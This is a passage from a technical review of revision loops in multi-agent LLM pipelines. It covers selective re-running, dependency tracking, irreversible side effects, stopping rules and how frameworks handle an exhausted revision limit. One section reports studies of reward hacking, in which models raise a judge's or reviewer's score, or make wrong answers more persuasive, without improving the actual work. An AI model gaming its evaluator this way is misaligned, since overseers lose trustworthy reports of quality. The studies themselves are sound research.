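### Ways to re-run less

Some systems try to limit how many agents re-run by making the feedback more precise. *SciDER* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system whose agents propose ideas, analyse data and run experiments. Its critic returns PASS or REVISE, with a written instruction for each of three criteria: accuracy, completeness and neutrality. Lin and colleagues intend these instructions to let agents "revise locally without re-running unaffected stages". But in the equations that define the next round, the idea, data and experiment agents each produce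 a new version every time, and no condition allows the program to skip one. An agent with nothing to fix could return its earlier work, but the system would still have to call it first.

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system that limits the damage from a failure by going back in two stages. The system builds a data pipeline in phases and saves the table that each phase produces. When a step fails, the system discards that step's output, restores the table from the previous phase and tries the current phase another way. If that fails repeatedly (the threshold is two), it abandons the plan and starts again from its original profile of the data, keeping a log of what went wrong. This works well when a phase fails because of its own code, but badly when the fault comes from an earlier phase, because restoring the previous table also restores the fault.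 The system can then recover only by starting again.

The hospital's fault might not trigger a retry in Khurana's system. The monitor warns when a step drops at least 30% of the rows and treats a 90% drop as critical, but the cleaner dropped only 10%. The system can also hold an agent to a contract about how many rows it returns. A contract requiring the same number as before would catch the loss, but a cleaner that removes duplicates is supposed to return fewer.

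*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes much finer distinctions, recording which fields each agent reads as well as which agents it depends on. The system is for users who change a request while agents are working on it, but a verdict that arrives in the middle of a job creates the same problem. REVISE keeps a piece of work only if the data the agent read, the decision that sent the job down that path and the upstream work are all unchanged, and any outside action the work would trigger is still authorised.

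The system then chooses one of five actions for each agent. It cancels affected work that is running, holds back affected work that is waiting, and recomputes affected work that has finished. It lets unaffected work continue if it is running and reuses it if it has finished. Suppose a reviewer sends the hospital's statistics back to the cleaner while the chart agent is still drawing. REVISE would keep the loader's table, stop the chart agent, hold back the report writer, and then run the cleaner and everything after it in order. AgentEnsemble would let the chart agent finish its chart of 900 patients.

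REVISE checks each result again before accepting it, because a revision can arrive after an agent has started but before it has read all its inputs. If the record of what an agent read is incomplete, the system re-runs everything after the earliest conflict, or the whole job if it can't identify a safe starting point.

In 15,939 test runs by Qi and colleagues, REVISE always produced the same outcome as a complete restart with the latest instructions. This shows that no stale work survived, but not that the work was good. On workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for agent pipelines, REVISE made 56.0% fewer model calls than a full restart and 43.6% fewer than redoing everything after the earliest conflict. With another framework, LLMCompiler, it saved 40.6% and 31.3% of the calls compared with the same two alternatives, but only 7.9% and 5.8% of the tokens, so the calls it avoided must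 have been short. In all 48 cases without detailed records, it did no better than a full restart.

How many calls a system like this saves depends on the dependency graph. If the statistics agent made the mistake, rerunning everything from that point in a fixed order would take four calls, including the reviewer's. REVISE would take three, because it would skip the charts, which don't use the statistics. If the cleaner made the mistake, both methods would take the same number of calls, because everything after the cleaner depends on it.

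A simpler idea is to ask a model whether each old result is still good. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) proves that no fixed rule can always determine this correctly from only the agent's own instructions and whether they have changed. The chart agent's instructions, for example, are the same whether or not the cleaner made a mistake, so a fixed rule based on them will either keep stale charts after a mistake or discard good charts when there was none.

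Chowdhury also tested an alternative in which the model classifies the change once and an ordinary program works out the consequences. On 188 invented cases, GPT-4o judging one result at a time achieved 28% of the possible savings over a restart and reused 30 stale results. With the alternative, GPT-4o and two other models achieved all of the possible savings and reused no stale results. These models are old, and newer ones may judge single results better, but the proof doesn't depend on the model's capability. A reviewer should therefore report what is wrong and where, and leave the program to work out what to re-run.

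### Dependencies missing from the graph

The closure rule holds only if the graph contains every real dependency. If the chart agent opened the statistics agent's file to choose the limits of an axis and nobody recorded it, a revision that started at the statistics would leave the charts stale. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, a model listed the dependencies in six project workspaces, three times each, and found 414 of 426. All the missing ones were in one workspace, where they kept the repair from reaching two stale items, so at least two of that workspace's 12 items would have stayed wrong however well the model made its first repairs.

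Developers of a fixed pipeline usually know the graph because they wrote it. The problem is harder when agents decide for themselves what to read. Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, tested this on 120 artificial workflows for choosing suppliers, scheduling jobs and allocating resources. An agent read some records and made a plan of about 15 decisions. A model then worked out from the log which facts and earlier decisions each decision depended on. The facts changed four times, and after each change the system reconsidered only the decisions that the graph pointed to. The table gives the share of plans that were entirely correct:

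| Method | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Redo every decision | 99.4% | 100% |
| Use the extracted graph | 87.6% | 73.3% |
| Use a verified graph | 98.0% | 100% |

The extracted graph cut the number of decisions under review to between five and six, but it saved only 3.0% of the total cost with Luna and 10.2% with Sol because building the graph also costs money. The verified graph would have saved over 40% if it had been available for free.

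Retinraj traced many of the failures to alternatives the agent had not needed to read about. If supplier A qualified at the start, the agent could make a correct plan without reading about suppliers B and C. When A later stopped qualifying, the graph had no link to the facts needed to choose between B and C. Sol's initial plans were all correct, but it read fewer of the relevant records than Luna, which may be why its graphs did worse. A log of what an agent read covers the information behind its original decision, but a repair may need information the agent never read.

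Missing links did far more harm than false ones. On 30 of the workflows, deleting about 30% of the links left no plan entirely correct, and following only direct links left 9.2% entirely correct. Adding false links hardly changed accuracy and mainly increased the number of decisions to review, from five or six to about nine. A developer who isn't sure whether one agent uses another's output should therefore include the link.

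Retinraj then gave the extracting model a list of every record and field, without the values, so it could include alternatives the agent hadn't read. On 60 new workflows, Sol got every plan right and cost 4.0% less than redoing everything. Luna got 84.8% of plans right, compared with 99.6% when it redid everything. Redoing every decision is hard to improve on for jobs of this size.

The opposite mistake is to discard too much. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) check whether each conclusion would survive if the premise it is linked to failed, and invalidate the conclusion only if it has no independent support. If the hospital's report takes its total number of patients from an admissions register, that figure is still valid whatever the cleaner did. This method suits an agent's memory, which holds many separate statements. It is less useful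 for a report that one agent writes in a single run, because the program can't easily redo only part of it.

### Actions that a re-run cannot undo

A re-run replaces an agent's output but doesn't undo anything the agent did outside the pipeline. If the statistics agent also emailed its averages to the hospital's ward managers, the re-run sends a second email, and the first is still in their inboxes.

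*Task-State Governance* (2026) separates actions that a later action can offset, such as sending a mistaken notice that a cancellation message can follow, from irreversible ones, such as completing a payment. Before a rollback, the system it describes shows the user which steps it would restore and marks the effects it can't reverse automatically. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases in which a program offsets an action but a consequence remains. For example, the program can email a correction to the managers, but if one of them has already cut a night shift because of the first averages, the email doesn't restore the shift. If the mail tool never confirmed the first email, the program may also be unable to determine whether it was sent.

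Re-runs can also repeat an action by accident. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), an agent that restarts from a saved state tends to word its requests slightly differently, so an outside system treats each one as new. A payment system that ignores only exact duplicates could then pay twice. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covered offered any way to roll back.

The safest approach is to delay an outside action until nothing can send the work back. *Atomix* (2026) tested this with emails in a workflow that could fail in five ways, with 100 trials of each. Sending first and compensating later wrongly released emails in four of the five. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying did so in two, tool failures and timeouts. Atomix holds each email until the program commits to the result, and it wrongly released none. Two older methods also wrongly released none but needed more code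 for every tool. All the methods delivered the 500 emails that were supposed to go. REVISE also delays its agents' outside actions until the final check.

In the hospital's pipeline, this means that no agent sends anything, and a separate step emails the report after the reviewer has passed it. Readers therefore don't receive a version that is revised before release, but they can still receive one with a fault that is found a week later. Acharya and colleagues' program can only record a retraction then and still counts the result as released, so somebody has to tell the people who have already read it.

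## Whether further rounds of revision improve the work

Each time the hospital's reviewer sends the table back to the cleaner, the pipeline makes five more model calls, and one of four things can happen. The cleaner may improve the table by restoring the missing patients. It may rewrite its notes but return the same 900 rows, leaving the patients missing. It may oscillate, restoring the patients along with the duplicates it had removed, then dropping both when the reviewer flags the duplicates. Or it may restore the patients but damage the table by changing a column of dates that was already correct.

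If revision improves ten reports and makes ten others worse by the same amount, the average score doesn't change, so the most useful experiments compare each item before and after revision.

### Most of the gain comes early

In studies that measure each round, the first revision usually produces most of the improvement. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) allowed two models up to three corrections on six benchmarks, and most of the gain came from the first. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), agents wrote and inspected equations for how materials deform. The equations' fit to brain tissue data improved slightly after the first refinement and not at all after the second.

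*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) tested a question-answering system for a scientific facility, set to revise nearly every answer. Its score for how well the sources supported its claims was about 0.89 without revision and 0.91 with one round. The score stayed level up to three rounds and dropped to between 0.81 and 0.84 with four or five, while the answers kept changing. The facility's own version stops after two rounds.

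Weaker models can benefit from more rounds of revision. In *CriticGEC* (2026), a trained critic helped other models correct Chinese grammar. Qwen2.5 scored 39.04 after one round and 46.27 after six, but a newer model trained for the task gained about two points from the first critique, and its score only fluctuated after that. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) counted how many revisions a small model, Gemma 3 4B, needed to reach the right answer on 100 logic puzzles. It needed four or more on 67 of them, so a limit of three would have left those unsolved.

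The path is often bumpy. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 11 set-ups, in which a supervisor comments on a solution, for one to four rounds. Only two never lost accuracy along the way. Four of the 11 show the range (GPQA consists of hard science questions, AIME of competition mathematics):

| Test and models | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
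|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, GPT-5.4 | 87.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| GPQA, Gemma 4 with GPT-OSS 20B | 68.2 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| AIME, GPT-5.4 Nano | 63.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| AIME, GLM-5.1 with Nemotron | 63.3 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The paper attributes the declines to supervisors that criticise correct steps, errors that accumulate with each regeneration, and comments that stop being useful once a solution is nearly right. Some of the changes in score are probably noise. The AIME scores are based on 30 questions, so the drop from 80 to 70 is a difference of three questions. The gains in the first and third rows are too large to dismiss as noise.

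### What revision does to sound work

Researchers first studied this question in self-correction, where a model reconsiders its answer without new evidence. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models frequently failed to improve their reasoning this way. In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues argued that studies often overstated the benefits because they used impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons. Some of the reported gains depended on telling the model which answers were wrong.

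Newer models do better, at least when they can check an answer. Stav and colleagues asked five models to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a task where answers are hard to find but easy to verify. One revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 76% to 94% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of problems. On a set of multiple-choice puzzles, though, Haiku's score barely changed, from 35.0% to 34.5%, because revision corrected 12.75% of its answers but made 13.25% wrong. In a word game, Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse.

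Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic behind such results. Let a be the share of answers that are correct before revision, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h the share of correct answers that it breaks. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)r − ah

which is positive only if a is below r/(r + h). Llama-3.1-70B got 89% of 3,270 reading questions right at first. Revision fixed 122 of its 349 wrong answers (35%) and broke 159 of its 2,921 correct ones (5.4%). It was far better at fixing than at breaking, and accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because there was so much more to break. With those rates, revision helps only if fewer than 86.6% of the first answers are correct.

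Zhang tested 29 open models and found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on that reading test, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Instructions that pushed the model harder to change its answer did more harm.

A pipeline with a reviewer should do better than unaided reflection, because it revises only what the reviewer rejects. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five models by telling them only whether their first answer was right. They kept at least 97% of their correct answers, and their accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided reflection. In separate runs of up to five passes without that signal, there was almost no improvement after the first revision.

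A real reviewer, however, sometimes rejects correct work. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), a challenge with no specific criticism made GPT-5.2 abandon 4 of 20 correct answers, while more compliant models abandoned none. A critique of the reasoning caused no such reversals as long as it didn't also include a statement that the model had been wrong. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that a revise verdict should describe the specific fault without a general statement that the work is wrong.

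The reviewer should also identify exactly where the fault is. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent drafts proposals for telescope time and another reviews them. When the reviewer didn't quote the passage it objected to, the drafting agent often changed unrelated sections and sometimes spoiled correct text. The researchers therefore made the reviewer cite the passage.

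Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, enforce the same idea in code. A small model writes medical notes in four sections, and evaluators check each note against the conversation between doctor and patient. Asking the model to preserve the good sections didn't work well enough, and fixing one section sometimes left text copied into another. So the program now takes only the rejected sections from the new version and keeps the rest unchanged. This works less well if a correction in one section makes another out of date, as happens with the hospital's charts and statistics.

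### Good versions that the loop throws away

In *ControlScope*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) studied revising a program while it ran. An agent wrote a program to carry out a task with files. Between the program's calls to outside tools, a reviewer could leave the program alone, edit the next call or rewrite the rest of the program. On 20 tasks, a reviewer that reasoned at length raised the number of successes from 13 to 15 or 16. With a fast reviewer, the number was between 10 and 13.

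Two of the failing runs came from one task, sorting files into folders by date. The program hit a real error, a missing folder, and the reviewer responded by rewriting it 71 times in one run and 62 times in the other. The researchers replayed each rewrite from the moment the reviewer made it and let it run without interruption within its original budget. Of the 71 rewrites, 49 met the goal, as did 46 of the 62. In both runs, the reviewer had repeatedly written a program that worked and then replaced it before it could finish.

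Ning and colleagues tested whether keeping the first revision and stopping review would improve results, using 23 runs in which the reviewer had rewritten the program at least once. No run did better, and three did worse because a later rewrite had completed a repair that the first one left unfinished. With the fast reviewer, 5 of 10 runs succeeded with continued revision and 4 with only the first revision. With the slower reviewer, 9 of 13 succeeded with continued revision and 7 with only the first.

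Three changes out of 23 could easily be chance (an exact sign test gives p = 0.25), so the comparison found no benefit but is not good evidence of harm. The 71 and 62 rewrites are also weaker evidence than their numbers suggest, because many of them are similar. The two findings are still compatible, since a loop can produce many good versions without their position in the sequence showing which ones they are. Always keeping the first version preserves early successes but loses the runs that were right only later. Both kinds of run needed a test of whether the current program was working.

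A milder rule, which required the program to complete five calls after each rewrite before the next review, had much the same result. On 20 new programs, it cut the models' output by 19.4% and reduced successes from 14 to 13. In the run that succeeded only without the rule, the reviewer had eventually found a way to read 300 files in one call.

### Rules for deciding when to stop

Several systems try to detect when a loop has stopped making progress. Shrivastava compared stopping rules on 60 questions that require combining facts from several passages. A small model acted as writer, critic and judge for six rounds, and Shrivastava then applied each rule to the same sequence of drafts to see where it would stop. One rule represented each draft's meaning as a list of numbers, e, and measured the distance between consecutive drafts as 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁). It stopped the loop after two distances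 in a row below 0.06. The full version also had a quality gate, which stopped the loop when the judge's score no longer rose.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens, against six rounds | Score, against six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Stop when the meaning settles | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
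| Full version with the quality gate | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The quality gate failed because it called the judge in every round, which used more tokens than it saved by stopping early. The rule based on meaning cut token use by 38%, but a fixed limit of three rounds cut it further with the same quality. Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing because the critic never approved anything within six rounds.

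The first draft scored highest of the practical options, though its lead could be chance. These questions have short answers, which leave little to improve. In reply to one question, whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the answer grew from 16 words to 162 by the fourth round. Shrivastava argues that the large gap in the last row makes finding the best round the main open problem. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the same noisy scores were used to choose the best round and to measure it, so some of those rounds scored well by chance.

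*Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) tests a system that checks 40 research hypotheses against published papers. The system stops when fewer than 10% of its claims change status or shift noticeably in confidence. A fixed schedule of three rounds went on too long in 62.5% of cases and used 2.4 times as many model calls as this stopping rule. However, the system asks a person for clarification between rounds, and in this test the only reply was that there was no additional context. The claims didn't change after the first round in 36 of 40 runs, so the rule barely differed from a fixed limit of one round.

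By Eze's definition, 77.5% of the runs under the new rule also stopped too early, with more than 30% of their claims unresolved. The figure was 85% with three rounds. Extra rounds did not help here because they brought no new evidence, and a better stopping rule can't add any.

Wang and colleagues stop the telescope loop when two drafts are more than 0.90 similar and the score has changed by less than one point, or after three rounds. They check both similarity and score because the writer sometimes answers serious criticism with a near-duplicate of its old draft, and the score can stay the same by luck even when the draft has changed a lot. The test detects a stalled loop, but it would also stop the hospital's report writer from trying again after it had reworded one sentence and still left out the same 100 patients.

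Stopping at the first round that finds few defects is risky when the work has many connected parts. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, had Claude agents check the 7,152 lines of instructions for a pipeline of seven agents, with defects fixed between rounds. The nine rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. Stopping after the fourth round, which found only two, would have missed 14 more. In one of those, an agent wrote a field called "priority_score" but the next agent expected "fix_priority".

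Some of the later defects came from earlier fixes. For example, removing a setting in round five made an entry in the change history wrong, which the auditors caught in round six. But the auditors also read one file at a time in the first two rounds and did not read all eight together until the sixth, so it is unknown how many of the later defects a full audit would have found at the start.

Calboreanu stopped after one clean pass but recommends requiring two in a row, because a model's findings vary from run to run. In a smaller test with known defects, Claude missed one defect in one of its three runs, and a second pass could well catch it. Grok missed a different defect in all three runs, so repeating the same audit wouldn't help. Requiring two clean passes also works only if the reviewer eventually stops reporting problems, and Shrivastava's critic never did.

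### Scores that rise without the work improving

Measuring progress by the reviewer's own verdicts can make a revision loop look much more effective than it is. In Wang and colleagues' study, one model both wrote and judged telescope proposals, and the share it accepted rose from about 33% to 99% after one revision. In a separate test, a single reviewer of this kind rejected only 58% of abstracts that the researchers had deliberately spoiled, so the 99% mainly shows that the revisions satisfied this reviewer.

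*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied a model that both revised and graded essays. Over repeated rounds, its grades diverged from those of human raters using the same criteria. "Reward hacking" means improving a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that when a model was trained with a judge that had no access to the right answers, its wrong answers became more persuasive and its accuracy did not improve. On 1,319 mathematics problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% after. The effect should be weaker in a revision loop, which doesn't retrain the writer, but the writer can still infer from the reviewer's comments what will satisfy the reviewer.

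Agents can also improve an ordinary metric without improving the real task. According to *SpecBench* (2026), this happened in 73.8% of cases on one benchmark and 46.8% on another when agents repeatedly optimised code.

The results for the medical notes are less clear. With up to four revisions, the share of the small model's notes that passed rose from 26.8% to 83.2%, and dangerous fabrications fell from 26 to 6. The notes also became less similar to the reference notes, but this isn't necessarily a loss, because the references were less complete than the evaluators required and only 32.4% of them passed. The evaluators' score for whether the sections fitted together fell slightly, from 0.803 to 0.777. Fatehi and colleagues reasonably conclude that revision made the notes more acceptable under a strict rubric.

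*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) tested revision with an exact measure of similarity to the correct code, which was not shown to the model when it judged or revised. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turned pictures of tables into code, judged the result and revised it seven times. On 476 financial tables, average similarity fell from 0.792 to 0.772; 41.6% of tables got worse and 23.9% got better. On 272 tables from other documents, the average stayed level, but about a quarter of the tables got worse.

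Some of the eight versions were better, but the judge couldn't reliably identify them. It gave tied scores to about half of the differing pairs of financial tables, and the versions it scored highest were worse on average than the first attempts. In a smaller comparison, revision did the same damage when the program withheld the judge's comments and only asked for an improvement. In a run without comments, an instruction to leave the structure alone unless the picture clearly required a change reduced severe losses from 3.6% to 0.8% of financial tables, but it didn't raise the average. Some of the measured damage came from a clash between two reasonable ways of coding a heading, and the average decline didn't recur in later runs, so the evidence that revision did damage is weaker than the evidence that the judge couldn't reliably choose the better versions.

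### Where to set the limit

Zhang's arithmetic gives a rough way to choose a number. Suppose that every round fixes 35% of flawed reports and breaks 5.4% of sound ones, as with Llama-3.1-70B, and that a further round pays for itself only if it lowers the risk of a flaw by two percentage points, as in the earlier cost example. The share of sound reports then develops like this:

| Sound at first | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | Revisions worth making |
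|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64.8% | 73.6% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 83.9% | 4 |
| 80% | 82.7% | 84.3% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 1 |
| 90% | 88.6% | 87.8% | 87.3% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 0 |

All three rows approach 86.6%. At that level, each further round would break about 4.7% of all the reports and fix the same number, so reports would keep switching between sound and faulty while the average stayed steady. Real loops probably stop improving sooner, because revision fixes the easy faults first. A reviewer that seldom rejects sound work raises the limit, since revision can only break work that the reviewer sends back.

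For capable models and a reviewer that contributes only its opinion, one or two revisions is a sensible limit. The default of three rounds in Anthropic's outcomes feature is about right, but using the maximum of 20 needs a better reason than the hope that more rounds will help. Four or five revisions make sense when first drafts are poor, when the model is weak, or when each round brings new evidence, such as the result of running the code. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Those models should write better first drafts, which argues for fewer revisions, but they may also introduce fewer errors when they revise.

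A developer can test whether further revisions improve the work by running a sample of jobs with a high revision limit and checking every version against something other than the reviewer. The reviewer's acceptance rate is not enough. For the medical notes, it rose by 39 points with the first revision, 9 with the second and 4 with each of the next two, but some of that rise may come from giving flawed notes more chances to pass.

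Whatever the limit, the program should keep every version, because the last one may not be the best. In the hospital's pipeline, it could compare each table with the original file and discard any that were missing a patient without a recorded reason. If the second table passed and the third didn't, the program should go back to the second.

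## What happens when the revision limit is reached without approval

Suppose the hospital's pipeline allows two revisions, and the reviewer returns a revise verdict on all three versions of the report. The program can't send the report back again, so it has to release the third version, stop the job or hand it to a person. The revise verdict doesn't determine which, because it calls for another revision and the program no longer allows one. The developer chooses in advance, often by picking a framework and keeping its default.

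### What the limit counts

A limit of three can allow three or four versions of the work, depending on whether the first one counts. *Improve Agent Output with Reflection Workflows*, from the data-streaming software company Confluent, describes a loop between a "drafter" and a "critic". The limit applies to rounds of drafting and criticism, so the first draft counts toward it. *Tasks*, a guide to the CrewAI framework for teams of agents, describes a limit on retries after a failed check, so the first attempt doesn't count.

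Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) counts passes through a list of agents. In the main sample in ADK's *Loop template workflow agent*, one agent writes a first draft before the loop starts. Each pass runs a critic, then an agent that rewrites the draft.

| System | What a limit of three counts | Versions | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confluent | Rounds of drafting and criticism | 3 | 3 |
| CrewAI | Retries | 4 | 4 |
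| AgentEnsemble | Retries of one phase | 4 | 4 |
| ADK's sample | Passes through critic and rewriter | 4 | 3 |

AgentEnsemble has two limits, and they multiply. By default, a reviewer can send a phase back twice and can send each direct predecessor back twice. That sounds like at most five runs of the reviewed phase, the original and four repeats, but the pseudocode in the design document allows nine. An attempt counter starts at 0, and each retry adds one until the counter reaches 2, so the phase can run three times on the same input. After the third run the reviewer can't get another retry, but it can still send the predecessor back, which resets the counter to 0. Two resets give three versions of the input, with up to three runs on each:

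(2 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 9

The predecessor limit applies to each predecessor separately, so a phase with two predecessors could run (2 + 1) × (4 + 1) = 15 times.

Suppose the hospital's loader runs in the first phase, the cleaner, statistics agent and chart agent in the second, and the report writer in the third, with a reviewer for the report. In the worst case, the loader takes one call and the second phase, the writer and the reviewer take nine each, for a total of 28 calls, compared with six for a job that passes first time. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, warns that costs multiply like this whenever one loop runs inside another, and recommends a ceiling that accounts for this.

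LangGraph's built-in limit counts "super-steps" rather than revisions. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, explains that agents running in parallel share a super-step. A graph that uses up its steps stops with the error described in LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*. In the hospital's pipeline, a revision that starts at the cleaner takes four super-steps, because the statistics and charts share one, while a revision by the report writer takes two. Eight spare steps would therefore allow two revisions from the cleaner or four from the writer. A complex graph can also run out of steps without being stuck, in which case LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* suggests raising the limit. A developer who wants exactly two revisions needs a separate counter.

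### Release, stop or hand over

When the retries run out without approval, AgentEnsemble logs a warning, accepts the last output and starts the phases that were waiting for it. By then it has discarded the earlier attempts, so it can't go back to an earlier version if the last one is worse.

Confluent also returns the last draft. Its critic has only two verdicts, "APPROVED" and "REQUIRED_CHANGES", so a critic that keeps objecting can delay a draft but never block it. An AgentEnsemble reviewer can block a draft by returning REJECT, but it would need to know that the current attempt is the last. The design puts the attempt number in the prompt of the agent that redoes the work, but doesn't mention giving it to the reviewer.

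In Google's framework the loop simply ends. According to ADK's *Class LoopAgent*, it runs until one of its agents signals that it should stop or until it hits the maximum, and a later agent can then read the text it left behind. The text itself doesn't show which of these happened. (In Python and Go, version 2.0 of ADK replaced this kind of loop with more flexible workflows.)

According to CrewAI's current guide, the agent keeps trying until the check passes or the retries run out. The guide doesn't cover what happens once there are no retries left. One of CrewAI's tests, in a copy on Glama, allows no retries, makes the check crash and passes only if an exception is raised. The test doesn't show what happens when a working check keeps rejecting the output.

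LangGraph's error stops unapproved work from going any further, but it may also discard that work. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a question on LangChain's forum, the developer nirgi wanted to stop an agent before it reached the limit because the error seemed to discard everything the agent had produced.

A separate counter avoids this but is easy to get wrong. In a lesson on the teaching site Brain Drip, one model writes jokes and another grades them. The code takes the "accept" branch if the grade is "funny" or after three attempts, so an unfunny third joke takes the same branch as a funny one. The program still has the grade, and a separate branch for giving up would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

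When Anthropic's outcomes feature runs out of revision rounds, it returns the result `max_iterations_reached` and still lets the caller download the files. This is a better design, though the label helps only if the caller checks it.

Macedo likewise argues that a loop should end in a named state, such as success, blocked, stalled or exhausted, and that an exhausted budget should never count as success. Macedo read and classified 50 loops in a public collection, and 74% named their end states. However, these loops are instructions for coding agents, which may not follow them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement at the software company Vercel, where each run ends as success, flawed, blocked or manual, only successes ship, and a human maintainer has to approve every merge.

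EvidenceNet, a system for checking whether agents have configured a computer network correctly, stops the workflow if the network still fails its test after one round of repairs. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, built it for networks where no agent can see everything. In their prototype, each agent controls one router, and a program collects fresh readings from the routers and tests them against a list of requirements. The researchers allow only one round of repairs because repeated changes to a network could do harm.

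One repair round was enough in their experiment. They introduced three different faults, one at a time. All nine runs with a repair round ended with a working network, and all nine without one failed. The agents sent commands to all three routers every time, although only one was faulty. Because every repair worked, no run reached the limit, so the experiment supports allowing a repair but hardly tests the rule for stopping.

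The last option is to ask a person. Lavern's *Evaluator Agent System Prompt*, part of a system for legal documents, sends work to human review if it still fails after two revisions. It does the same whenever the evaluator's confidence is below 0.60, whatever the work's score, because low confidence means the evaluator had too little material to judge properly.

The programming site Baeldung builds a small coding pipeline in which a ticket becomes "the human's problem" after three cycles without a pass. The limit appears only in the evaluator's instructions. Each evaluator starts afresh with the code change, the ticket and the programmer's note, so it has no record of how many cycles came before. The limit works because a person runs the loop by hand and can count the cycles. A program running the loop would have to count them itself.

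Handing jobs over to a person also takes time. If a pipeline runs 1,000 jobs a day and 5% end without approval, a person has to handle 50 jobs, which takes more than eight hours at ten minutes each. The person needs the last version and the reviewer's objections, and preferably the earlier versions too, since one of them may be better.

### Why not just carry on?

The argument for releasing the last draft is that a whole pipeline shouldn't stall because one output wasn't approved. In *Coping with ContentPolicyViolationError when using OpenAI o4-mini*, a CrewAI user describes a report that needs 14 inputs and fails completely if one task fails. Those failures came from a content filter, but a reviewer that stops the job would have the same effect. If each of the 14 tasks independently had a 5% chance of ending without approval, about half of all reports (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%) would never be produced.

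The reviewer may also be impossible to satisfy. Shrivastava's critic approved nothing in six rounds, so a pipeline that waited for its approval would have produced nothing. An imperfect report can also be worth having. In the earlier cost example, releasing a draft was better than aborting if the draft had less than a 20% chance of being flawed. If the hospital needs the report for a meeting this afternoon, an abort might cost 60 instead of 20, and releasing would be better if that chance were below 60%. Repeated objections should raise the estimated chance of a flaw, but by less if the reviewer often objects to sound work.

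These are good reasons to keep the pipeline moving, but it can do so without treating the draft as approved. The report with 14 inputs can include 13 and note that one is missing. An insurer can put a disputed claim in a separate table and process the others. Later agents can even work from an unapproved draft, as long as everything they produce from it is also labeled unapproved and nothing irreversible happens before someone checks the draft. AgentEnsemble instead writes the warning to a log and passes the draft to later phases as if the reviewer had approved it.

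If a reviewer hardly ever approves anything, the developer should fix the reviewer. Releasing every output that reaches the revision limit hides the problem, because the pipeline seems to work while the reviews only add to its running cost.

### Unapproved claims in a table of approved ones

Confluent illustrates its loop with insurance claims. A customer describes damage, and the drafter turns the description into a record with fields such as incident type, severity and estimated cost. The critic checks the record for missing fields, contradictions and doubtful assumptions. The loop allows three rounds, and a query writes the results to a table called `claims_intake_approved`.

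According to the guide's introduction, the loop emits only approved output, and the notes on the example repeat that only the approved record goes into the table. But where the guide describes how the loop ends, it says the loop returns the last draft if it reaches the limit without approval. These statements contradict each other when the critic has rejected a claim three times.

The sample query doesn't resolve the conflict, because it inserts every response the loop returns, whether or not the reviewer approved it. If the loop returns the third draft, that draft goes into the table of approved claims. The table has columns only for the claim number, customer number and record, so nobody could pick out the unapproved claims later.

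The loop also returns a `status` field with each response, which the query names but then discards. The guide never defines this field or lists its values, so it's unclear whether a developer could filter on it to exclude unapproved output. It may indicate only whether the call ran without an error. The quickest way to find out is to write a critic that always demands changes, set the limit to one round and look at what `status` contains. If the field doesn't distinguish approval from running out of rounds, the developer needs another check before the insert.

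Confluent is stricter about technical failures than about rejections. If the drafter or the critic fails during the loop, the whole request fails at once, so a claim that the critic could not review never enters the table. A claim that the critic rejected three times is still added.

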